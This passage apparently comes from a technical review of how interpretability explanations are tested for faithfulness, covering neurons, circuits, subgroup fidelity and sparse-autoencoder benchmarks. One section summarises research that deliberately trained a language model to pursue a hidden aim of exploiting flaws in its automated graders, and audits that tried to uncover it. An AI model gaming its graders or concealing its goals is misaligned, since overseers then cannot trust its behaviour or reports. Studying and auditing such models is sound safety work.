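Another approach is to study the model's own neurons instead of training a dictionary. In a language model, these neurons make up the MLP layers, which sit between the attention layers. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds that number times a fixed direction to the model's internal state. Because neurons are part of the model, they stay the same from one analysis to the next. Researchers turned to autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed to respond to many unrelated things.

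Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. Cammarata (2026) proposes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a network's own neurons and circuits are its natural building blocks, so researchers can study the network directly instead of studying a second model trained to imitate it.

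Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" for two inputs that have little in common, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automatic description of when this neuron is active doesn't mention John.

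That example shows why fixed units don't guarantee that an explanation is faithful. The neuron is the same on every run, and an automatic description of it could be too, while still missing what the neuron does. The neuron's stability is not evidence of faithfulness, because even a network with random weights has fixed neurons. Using neurons removes one source of error, the training of the dictionary, but analysts still have to test their description of each neuron.

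*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran such tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used it to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because even a vague description such as "American places" would be enough to tell passages that activate a Colorado neuron from random text. Passages about Utah would be harder to rule out with that description.

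A more demanding test switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with ones predicted from the description. Where the neuron was strongly active, the predicted activations undid 73% of the damage that any replacement could have. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture what strong activations respond to, though Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

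Weak activations are a larger gap. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations on each token raised one model's loss by only 2.9%, so an explanation of that model might safely ignore them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with the same limit on the loss. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token. The largest had to keep only 21.5%, but that was about twenty times as many neurons. Explaining one prediction completely would therefore mean reading more neuron descriptions for the larger model, even if every description were good.

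Descriptions of single neurons also have to add up to an explanation of the whole model. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. Before claiming that certain neurons store a fact, an analyst therefore has to intervene on them as a group and check whether other groups could have the same function. A list of MLP neurons also leaves out the attention layers, which move information between words, so it can't be a full account of the model.

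## Does one overall explanation represent all the cases it covers?

A global explanation summarises many cases at once, usually by averaging over them, and an accurate average can still describe some of the cases badly. Suppose a model follows rule A on 95% of its inputs and rule B on the other 5%, where the two rules always give opposite answers. An analyst who fits a single rule to the model's outputs will choose rule A. In resamples of 1,000 inputs, the minority's share has a standard deviation of

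$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05\times0.95}{1000}}\approx0.007,$$

so it is 5% give or take 0.7 percentage points. Rule B could win only if that share passed 50%, so rule A wins every time. Its fidelity is $0.95\times1+0.05\times0=0.95$ overall, but zero on the minority. Larger samples would only bring the share closer to 5%.

Importance rankings have the same problem. If group $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the data and a feature has importance $\phi_k$ in that group, its average importance is

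$$\bar\phi=\sum_k\pi_k\phi_k.$$

Suppose a model applies rule A, which uses only income, to 95% of applicants and rule B, which uses only existing debts, to the other 5%. If each feature matters equally where the model uses it, debts get one nineteenth of the importance of income. Debts alone determine the decision for 5% of applicants and have no effect on the rest, but a reader of the ranking would conclude that they matter slightly for everyone. The ranking is stable and correct as an average, but it isn't representative of the different kinds of case it covers.

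An average can also be wrong about every case. An average-effect curve, or partial dependence plot, shows the model's mean output as the analyst sets one feature to each value in turn and leaves the others unchanged. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model containing the term $3x_1x_2$, where $x_2$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Raising $x_1$ by one unit changes the output by +3 in half the cases and −3 in the other half, so the average curve is flat. With 1,000 inputs, the standard error of its slope is about 0.1, so every resample will make $x_1$ look almost irrelevant. Mean absolute Shapley values wouldn't cancel like this, but they would show only the size of the effect, not its direction.

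*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) fits a model to real data on hourly bike rentals, with separate curves for working days and days off. At 8 a.m., the hour adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. A single curve averaged over both would misstate the hour's effect on each kind of day.

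Typical examples can mislead in much the same way. Researchers often name a neuron after reading the inputs that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this with four collections of text. For one neuron, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were questions about what songs mean, those from Wikipedia passages began with a date, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Another sample from any one collection would probably have suggested the same meaning, but the neurons they examined showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four collections.

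This happens partly because each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, where neighbouring sentences resemble each other. Even random directions in that space produced top sentences with a clear pattern about as often as neurons did. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommended testing an interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) took its examples from a mixed collection, and each set of top examples came from at least two parts of that collection. This makes misinterpretation less likely, but it could still happen if a neuron's strongest activations all fall in one kind of text.

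### Different sentences, different circuits

A circuit also depends on an average, because each connection's score is a mean over many sentence pairs. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, investigated why circuits vary as much as Méloux and colleagues had found. Part of the variation comes from the scoring method. EAP-IG multiplies the output's average slope by the total change in the connection's value. The method that Wu and colleagues propose, CEAP, multiplies each slope by the change in that step alone:

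$$\text{EAP-IG}=\frac{a_K-a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}g_k,\qquad \text{CEAP}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k).$$

Here $a_k$ is the connection's value after $k$ of $K$ steps from the corrupted input to the clean one, and $g_k$ is the slope of the output at that point.

Suppose the output rises one for one with the connection's value until the value reaches 0.2, and then stays flat. Changing the value from 0 to 1 then has a true effect of 0.2. If the change is made in two steps, from 0 to 0.2 and then to 1, EAP-IG gives $\tfrac12(1+0)\times1=0.5$, while CEAP gives $1\times0.2+0\times0.8=0.2$. Wu and colleagues prove that when the contributions of different connections add up, the exact form of CEAP's score ranks the connections by their true patching effects, whereas EAP-IG's score can rank them wrongly.

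Wu and colleagues compared methods for finding circuits, including CEAP and EAP-IG, on two sizes of GPT-2 and two of Pythia, using the "Mary and John", agreement and later-year tasks. For one sentence template at a time, such as "The [noun] next to the [nouns]", they found circuits on four samples of 1,000 sentence pairs and measured the overlap between each pair of circuits with the Jaccard index. CEAP's circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's and about as faithful. But they measured this stability within templates, so it is not evidence that a circuit averaged over all the templates would be stable.

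The templates were kept apart because different templates use different circuits. This was shown by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentence pairs from mixed templates. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for the agreement task fell into two groups according to template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Noise alone can't explain this, because it would have lowered the overlap within the groups too. Circuits also depended on the template in the other tasks and in the smaller Pythia model.

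In one case, a circuit found on one sentence template reversed the model's preference on another. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and", then used it on "The teachers the parent". The full model favoured the expected verb form there by 0.12 in probability, but with only the borrowed circuit intact, it favoured the wrong form by 0.22. This is a single pair of sentences, and the exchange worked better in the other direction, where the borrowed circuit kept 0.26 of the full model's 0.35 preference.

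Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. They add that an engineer who edits a task circuit can't rely on the edit's effect in untested templates. Sparse models, which are trained to use few connections, did not solve the problem. On a task about closing quotation marks in computer code, the overlap between templates was 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in the dense model closest to it in performance. The warning about editing is well founded. However, the whole model is a circuit that covers every template, so a comprehensive circuit may be unattainable only if it has to be small.

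The alternative is to explain the task template by template. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a circuit for each prompt, group similar circuits, and represent each group by the circuit closest on average to the others in it. On the "Mary and John" task, GPT-2 small's circuits split into two groups according to the order of the names. Pythia-160M's circuits split into many smaller groups according to the wording, so groups that suit one model may not suit another.

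In GPT-2's two groups, the same attention head helps to copy the answer but receives different signals. When the answer is the second of the two names, the head relies on a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". That cue can't work when the answer comes first, so the circuit then uses more general cues about sentence structure. A merged circuit would include the head but hide this difference. A language model wrote the signal descriptions, which Franco and colleagues call suggestive rather than conclusive.

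### A circuit can be faithful to two groups and still mix two mechanisms

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately mixed tasks that a model handles in different ways. One was addition. The other gave the model a list of objects, each in a lettered box, and asked it to name the object in one of the boxes. These are the faithfulness scores for Llama-3.1-8B:

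| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture of both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit, so even scoring each group separately would not reveal a problem. But its connections show that it was a combination of the two circuits: 55% were shared only with the box circuit, 15% only with the addition circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither. The mixed circuit represents both groups well for predicting behaviour, but it is wrong as an account of one mechanism behind both tasks.

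Overlap between circuits is a poor guide to whether two groups of cases share a mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the circuits for rare and common words overlap little but are still interchangeable. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components overlap a lot even between unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to their task.

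A better test is to run each group's circuit on the other group's cases. Rai and colleagues did this for 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as sentences with two or three names. They counted a transfer as failed only when the loss of faithfulness exceeded sampling noise. Circuits transferred in both directions in 43 pairs, in one direction in 86 and in neither in 7. Those seven pairs are the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms, because a one-way transfer may only mean that one mechanism includes the other. The totals mostly reflect the box task, which supplied 101 of the pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, circuits transferred both ways in all nine pairs, so a change of wording or length doesn't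 always involve a new mechanism.

A transfer test has to keep only the circuit's own connections. Many studies also keep every other connection that leaves a component in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping these extra connections raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, enough to hide a failure to transfer.

### Scoring each group separately

When the groups are known, an analyst can compute fidelity within each one and report the worst score alongside the overall score. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) uses both the largest gap between any group's fidelity and the average, and the mean gap among the groups. The mean gap alone isn't enough, because with twenty groups it can be small even if the explanation is useless for one of them.

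*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) measured such gaps for global surrogates, including small decision trees, and found differences in fidelity of up to 13.5%. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that for some groups the features an explanation lists may not be the ones driving the predictions, even if the predictions are fair. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, describes a study of healthcare predictions in which local explanations were less faithful and less stable for minority patients. The suggested reason is that the training data includes few of these patients, which makes the estimates noisier.

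*GESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) proposes comparing the stability of explanations across groups. This comparison would detect extra noise in a small group, but not the failure in the 95/5 example, where rule A is equally stable for everyone.

Scores for small groups are noisy. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) shows that the variance of a group's average score is $\sigma_g^2/n_g$, where $\sigma_g^2$ is the variance of the individual scores and $n_g$ is the number of cases. If a surrogate's true fidelity is 0.90 and the group has 50 cases, the standard error is 0.042, so the 95% interval extends about 0.08 on either side. The lowest of twenty such groups would score about 0.8 by chance alone. An analyst should therefore give an interval for each group and recheck the lowest-scoring group on new cases, which are often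 easy to get because they don't need true labels.

Scoring every case separately can create false alarms. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as the distance between circuit faithfulness and 1. Faithfulness divides the circuit's change in output by the full model's, so the score can be inflated when the full model's output barely changes. If the full model's change is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, unfaithfulness is 20, although the gap is only 0.2. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores usually came from sentences where the full model's change was close to zero, so they recommend summing each of the two changes over all the sentences before dividing. But errors in opposite directions cancel in those sums. Computing the sums separately for each template, and reporting them alongside the circuit error, would avoid the inflated scores without hiding a template that fails.

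Some bad cases are real failures of the explanation. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searched for the inputs on which two published circuits do worst. The circuits' outputs were very different from the full model's, even on inputs from the original task. Some failures followed a pattern. For instance, the "Mary and John" circuit did badly on sentences with a romantic context.

### Splitting the cases before averaging

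Often nobody knows the relevant groups in advance. Rai and colleagues look for them by recording which connections matter for each example and clustering examples with similar records. They then find a circuit for each group in the usual way. For comparison, they also divide the examples at random.

The clustering worked best where the differences were largest. In all seven pairs whose circuits transferred in neither direction, it put the two variants mostly in different clusters. In four of the seven, the resulting circuits were clearly faithful to different variants, and a fifth showed a weaker pattern. Random division produced circuits that differed in this way in two of the seven. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random division. Rai and colleagues set the number of clusters in these tests because the algorithm otherwise created too many. They rightly treat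 the clusters as hypotheses, because the records come from the same approximate scores that make circuits unstable.

Regional explanations do something similar for feature effects. Herbinger and colleagues measure how much a feature's effect in each case disagrees with its average effect, and use a decision tree to split the data where this most reduces the disagreement. In the $3x_1x_2$ example, one split on $x_2$ gives two regions with slopes of 3 and −3, leaving no disagreement within either. For a model of bike rentals, one level of splitting left 30% of the original disagreement in held-out data.

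The model with separate curves for working days and days off builds regions into the predictor. It uses one curve per feature where that is enough and splits the curve where the feature's effect depends on other features. On datasets where a flexible model beats a model with one curve per feature, splitting closes part of the accuracy gap. The table shows how the benefits and the amount to read grow with the number of levels. The last two columns are medians over 12 regression datasets.

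| Levels of splitting | Maximum regions | Disagreement left, bike rentals | Accuracy gap closed | Feature interactions to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 30% | 17% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 12% | 37% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 4% | 49% | 9.6 |

Each further level roughly doubles the interactions a reader has to consider but brings a smaller gain. Herbinger and colleagues warn that an effect that changes smoothly may need many regions, because it has no natural place to split. Extra curves also make mistakes more likely. In a small user study of the model with separate curves, 25 people answered only 54% of questions correctly from its plots. They answered 34% correctly from heatmaps of the interactions, although the study did not vary the order of the two formats.

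Splitting can also lower stability. Dividing the data into eight equal regions makes the standard error within each about 2.8 times as large, and the boundaries can move between samples. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, 71% of features kept the same splits, or stayed unsplit, in all five refits. An analyst who chose between explanations by stability alone would therefore tend to prefer the single average, even where it describes no case correctly.

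### When a description of the majority is enough

A bank manager who wants to know what mostly drives refusals can use rule A, as long as the report states that the rule covers 95% of applicants. An auditor checking how the bank treats the other 5% can't use it. A hospital also can't rely on a description of the majority if the missing cases are patients with a rare and dangerous disease, because those errors do harm far out of proportion to their number.

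The mix of cases may also change. If the minority's share in the 95/5 example grows from 5% to 40%, rule A's fidelity falls from 0.95 to 0.60.

Adding one exception is sometimes enough to make an explanation cover every case. If the minority consists of self-employed applicants, "rule A, but rule B for the self-employed" raises fidelity to 1 and is still easy to read. Language tasks are harder to cover this way. Wu and colleagues used 30 templates for subject–verb agreement alone, and a separate circuit for each would be a long explanation of one point of grammar. The two groups of templates they found in GPT-2 small suggest that far fewer circuits might be enough, if a circuit from one template also works on the others in its group.

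## How can a test of faithfulness itself be checked?

A faithfulness score can be noisy or measure the wrong thing. Two reasonable scores can also rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

### Keeping the features or removing them

DeYoung and colleagues introduced a widely used pair of scores in 2020, for explanations that pick out a set $R$ of input features. Write $s(x)$ for the model's score for its own prediction, such as a probability. Let $x^R$ be the input with only the features in $R$ kept, and $x^{\setminus R}$ the input with those features removed. Then

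$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x^R),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

An explanation scores well if the chosen features almost reproduce the prediction on their own (a low sufficiency score) and removing them weakens the prediction (a high comprehensiveness score).

Suppose a model scores 1.0 with three features present. It scores 0.8 from feature 1 alone, 0.3 from feature 2 alone, 0.8 from features 1 and 3, and 0.9 from features 2 and 3. The two scores then disagree about which single feature explains the prediction better:

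| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1.0 − 0.8 = **0.2** | 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1 |
| Feature 2 | 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 1.0 − 0.8 = **0.2** |

Feature 1 is nearly enough by itself, but features 2 and 3 together can replace it, so removing it does little harm. This example has no sampling error, so neither more data nor repeated measurement would remove the disagreement.

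Shanklin, Němeček and Biega prove a more general version in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They add a third measure, infidelity, which compares the changes that a list of importance values predicts with the changes that occur. For one model with four features, they give three explanations of the same output, each the best of the three on a different measure. Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so the conflict doesn't depend on the model behaving strangely.

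They trace the disagreement to an ambiguity in the explanations. The explanation "Feature 1" can mean that feature 1 is enough for the prediction, or that the prediction depends on it. In the example, the first claim is nearly true and the second is mostly false. A more accurate measure won't help until someone decides which claim the explanation makes.

### What can justify a choice of measure

According to Shanklin and colleagues, the choice can be based on what the explanation is about, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves. They apply this to the notices in which US lenders must state their principal reasons for refusing someone credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values. Their procedure takes the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile, divides it among factors such as credit history,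 and names the factors with the largest shares.

The result depends on the reference profile. The bank's researchers illustrated the method with a strong applicant, one at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short. An example in the official guidance also compares applicants with those at or just above the passing score. This part of their argument is convincing and considerably narrows the choice of profile.

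Interactions between factors are harder to settle. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to the log odds of default, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally, giving each interacting factor 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason from the notice to check it.

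Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone fails in a different case, when a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting just one changes nothing, so both are ranked as having no effect. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave open how to treat interactions. A lender should choose and justify its measure before seeing the results, because otherwise it could pick whichever gave the most convenient reasons.

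Their analysis covers only local explanations, but the same reasoning probably applies to global ones. Running a circuit with everything else disabled tests sufficiency, and disabling the circuit tests comprehensiveness. As the two-path network showed, a sufficient circuit can be used to predict behaviour, but an engineer who wants to remove a behaviour needs the comprehensiveness test.

### Networks built around a known circuit

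Once researchers have decided what claim a score should measure, they can check whether it does so correctly, but only on a model whose workings they already know. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that there is no established way to get unique or provably correct circuits for real-world transformers. Researchers therefore build networks around circuits they have designed themselves.

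The tool Tracr compiles a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, but the resulting network looks unlike a trained one. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of its weights and activations are zero, and that it never stores several features in overlapping directions, which trained networks are thought to do. A method could do well on such a network just by looking for the parts that aren't zero.

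InterpBench contains 86 networks that carry known circuits but have more natural weights. For most of them, the researchers started from a compiled network and trained a new one to work the same way:

1. Assign each step of the known circuit to a component of the new network.
2. Swap intermediate values between runs on different inputs, in both networks, and train the new one to give the same output as the old one.
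3. Swap values in the components that have no assigned step, and train the new network so that its output doesn't change.
4. Train it to give the right answers when nobody intervenes.

Without the third step, a network could pass the other tests even if its unassigned components contributed to its output. The researchers trained their 16 main networks until each passed the swapping tests on every validation case. They also compared these networks with ordinarily trained ones by removing the components that a circuit-search method had rejected. The removals affected accuracy in consistently more similar ways in these two groups than in compiled and ordinary networks.

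These networks made it easier to compare search methods. Gupta and colleagues found a clear advantage for ACDC, which tests connections one by one, over a method that learns which components to keep ($p\approx0.0004$). An earlier comparison, on circuits that people had worked out by hand, was much less clear. EAP-IG was competitive with ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly, as one might expect, since it fails where the output has levelled off.

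### When the better circuit gets the lower score

A good search method is little help if the score ranks the wrong circuit above the right one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the score separately from the search. They took ten InterpBench networks and four published circuits from language models, and made altered circuits by swapping some components or connections for others. They always compared two circuits of the same size.

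Their main faithfulness score measures how close a circuit's output probabilities are to the full model's. They then checked how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model on new prompts. They counted a pair of circuits as misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness score matched the model's answer less often.

The results depended on what replaced the signals from outside the circuit. In the InterpBench networks, the score misranked 0.7% to 16.3% of the pairs of altered circuits when the replacements came from other prompts, and 8.4% to 70.2% when they were zeros. In one network, the researchers also compared the known circuit with altered ones. With zeros, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 71.7% of these pairs, and the higher-ranked circuit agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often on average.

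Geng and colleagues blame the replacements, which give components inside the circuit inputs that they would not get in normal use. A circuit can therefore score well because it copes with those inputs. When they restored some of the model's original signals, they reversed 96 of 100 persistent misrankings. They had selected these 100 cases, so the result shows that the replacements contribute to misrankings, but not how many they cause overall.

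The lower rates are weaker evidence that the score is faulty. Similar probabilities don't guarantee matching answers, because a tiny change can flip an answer when the model is almost undecided. Some misrankings may be conflicts between two reasonable measures, like the one in the three-feature example. The check on new prompts also used replacements from other prompts, which favours scores that do the same. But this doesn't easily explain the results with zeros, where a score often ranked a much worse circuit above one known to be correct.

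The problem also occurs in circuits that researchers didn't deliberately alter. Among circuits that four search methods found in language models, the score misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, even when the replacements came from other prompts.

### Planting a shortcut or a hidden aim

Researchers can also plant a behaviour without specifying the circuit behind it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image classifiers to rely on artificial cues, such as a tag or a blurred background, and tested whether explanations revealed them. The explanation methods were ineffective when the user didn't already know which cue to look for, especially if it was hard to see, like the blur. Some also pointed to a cue that the classifier didn't use. A test that uses planted behaviours therefore needs unaltered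 models too, because a method that reported a shortcut in every model would find all the planted ones.

More recently, researchers have planted aims in language models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in its training, even by exploiting their flaws. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three found it. The fourth could only talk to the model, while the others also had its weights and training data.

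*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), by Bricken, Wang and colleagues, tested an AI agent on a similar investigation. A single run found the hidden aim about 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many runs raised this to 42%.

These success rates are for whole investigations, which combined sparse autoencoders with conversations and searches of the training data. If a team found the aim by searching the data, its success is not evidence that its autoencoder's features were faithful. To test one tool, researchers would have to compare investigations with and without it.

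### Dictionaries tested on known features

For feature dictionaries, researchers can generate artificial activations from features they have chosen. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 of them to make each artificial activation. They trained four types of autoencoder and gave each the right dictionary size and number of active features. They counted a feature as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

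| Autoencoder | Recovered, equally common features | Recovered, unequally common features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7% to 9% |

When the features were equally common, the three unsuccessful types still reproduced about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, which chooses the strongest features across a batch of inputs instead of for each input separately, recovered 3 of the 3,200. TopK solved the task almost completely, so the task was possible.

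With unequal frequencies, which are more realistic, all four types reproduced about 71% of the variance. They recovered mostly the commonest features. A short calculation helps to explain how so few features could be enough. The researchers drew each feature's frequency from a log-uniform distribution between $10^{-5.5}$ and $10^{-1.2}$. The commonest 8% then have frequencies above about $10^{-1.54}$, and their share of all activity is approximately

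$$\frac{10^{-1.2}-10^{-1.54}}{10^{-1.2}-10^{-5.5}}\approx0.55.$$

An autoencoder can reproduce much of the variance while missing most of the features, because a rare feature contributes little to the average error even if it represents something important.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features occur together, and some are special cases of others, as "golden retriever" is of "dog". They used the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and is 1 for perfect detection, to measure how well each learned feature detects its closest true one. The best autoencoders reached about 0.88, while classifiers trained with the correct answers averaged 0.974. So the information was present in the activations, but the autoencoders didn't fully separate it. The type of autoencoder that reconstructed the activations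 best was poor at finding the true features.

The two studies disagree about which type of autoencoder is best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka autoencoders, which must also reconstruct the activations from smaller parts of their dictionaries, recovered features best. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own versions on the same benchmark, Matryoshka came last of four. The two studies used different training settings and slightly different recovery scores. So even when the true features are known, a ranking of methods can depend on details unrelated to those features.

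### Autoencoders with random parts

On real language models, the true features are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual scores could tell a trained dictionary from a partly random one. The null tests described earlier randomised the language model. Here the language model stayed trained, and the researchers restricted the autoencoder in one of three ways:

- With a frozen decoder, each feature's direction was random and stayed fixed.
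- With a frozen encoder, the pattern that each feature responds to was random and stayed fixed.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction could move, but only while its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above.

Everything else in the autoencoders was trained as usual. The main tests used a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features and 500 million tokens of text. The summary figures look very close. Automatic descriptions scored 0.87 for the restricted autoencoders and 0.90 for the trained ones, and the scores for causal editing were 0.73 and 0.72. But these figures use the best restricted version on each test, and no single version did equally well on everything. These are the averages for BatchTopK over three random seeds:

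| Version | Variance reproduced | Predicting a concept from one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Causal editing tests whether changing features can switch a model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan while leaving its answer for the language spoken in Paris as French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first part and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is therefore only slightly better than doing nothing, while the soft-frozen decoder matches the trained one. In the two other layers tested, even fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53. None of the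 autoencoders edited facts well in those layers, so we can learn little from the small gaps between their scores.

The soft-frozen version also has more room to learn than its name suggests. Suppose a feature's starting direction $w$ is perpendicular to a true feature $u$, and both have length 1. The direction

$$0.8w+0.6u$$

satisfies the restriction and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the true feature. Korznikov and colleagues prove that a random start is almost certain not to be within 0.8 of any given feature, so the autoencoder can't represent that feature exactly. But it can still learn a good deal about it, and its encoder is free to learn exactly when the feature should be active.

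A stricter version, with the limit at 0.95, gives stronger evidence. A direction can then reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with a feature perpendicular to its starting point. Causal editing still scored 0.681 and prediction from one feature 0.637, so scores this high are possible without accurate directions.

The description score measures whether people or models can tell from a description when a feature is active. The encoder can still learn when to activate each feature if the directions are frozen, so a high score is unsurprising in that case. Freezing the encoder is the more relevant comparison, and only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7 in that test. The description score can therefore detect a random encoder, but it can't verify the directions.

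The fully trained autoencoders did better overall. They were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 comparisons of prediction from one feature, and 20 of 30 comparisons of causal editing. With only three seeds per version, the remaining comparisons could also have missed real differences. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not of autoencoders in general. They recommend training the restricted versions alongside any new autoencoder and reporting the gap between them on each score.

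They also noticed that most directions stayed near their random starting points early in training, even after reconstruction was good. This may be one reason autoencoders with different seeds learn different features.

A later comparison shows that some scores do separate trained and random dictionaries. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical-trial prediction, a larger share of feature names passed verification for the trained dictionary than for the random one ($z=5.1$). The best single features also matched attributes of the trials better, with an F1 score 0.18 higher than the 0.221 for random directions. But the trained dictionary was only 1.8 percentage points better at predicting whether a trial would be completed, with an interval from −1.2 to 4.9, so predictive accuracy would have been a poor test of whether the dictionary had learned anything.

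### A score can be stable and wrong

The difference between stability and faithfulness applies to tests as well as explanations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six scores from a standard suite for autoencoders, first by repeating each test on the same autoencoder with new random seeds. The combined causal-editing score varied by 0.2% of its average, and the description score by 0.5%. Both scores are very repeatable, but Korznikov and colleagues had found that partly random autoencoders could nearly match trained ones on them.

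To test whether scores are also correct, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations with known features. A good score should rank the autoencoders roughly in order of their true quality. Chanin could test three kinds of score this way, but not those that use causal editing, which needs a real language model, or descriptions, which need real text.

Predicting concepts from a few features measured dictionary quality fairly well on the most realistic tasks, in which a concept combined features inside and outside the autoencoder's range. With 16 features per concept, its rank correlation with true quality was 0.82. But on tasks about a single feature, almost every autoencoder was over 99% accurate, although the average similarity between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. These tasks were too easy to distinguish good dictionaries from mediocre ones, which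 may also partly explain why random dictionaries do so well on similar tests.

To compute another score, researchers train a classifier for each of several related concepts, such as professions, and switch off the dictionary features that matter most to one of them. If the dictionary is good, this should damage only that concept's classifier. At the standard setting of ten features, the score had almost no correlation with true quality (−0.03).

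A third score takes a classifier that has learned a misleading cue and measures how much of its bias disappears when the features linked to the cue are switched off. Chanin included a perfect dictionary, made from the true features, and 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than it did. When the test switched off 500 features instead of ten, the correlation between score and true quality was −0.64, so better dictionaries tended to score worse. One possible reason is that a perfect dictionary may store the cue in a single feature, so switching off hundreds more would remove useful information, whereas a worse dictionary may spread the cue over many features.

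On a real language model, the last two scores both fell during training when the test switched off 500 features. A researcher who trusted them would conclude that the untrained autoencoder was better. Comparing checkpoints this way can help researchers spot a faulty score when the true features are unknown, although a score that rises during training can still be wrong.

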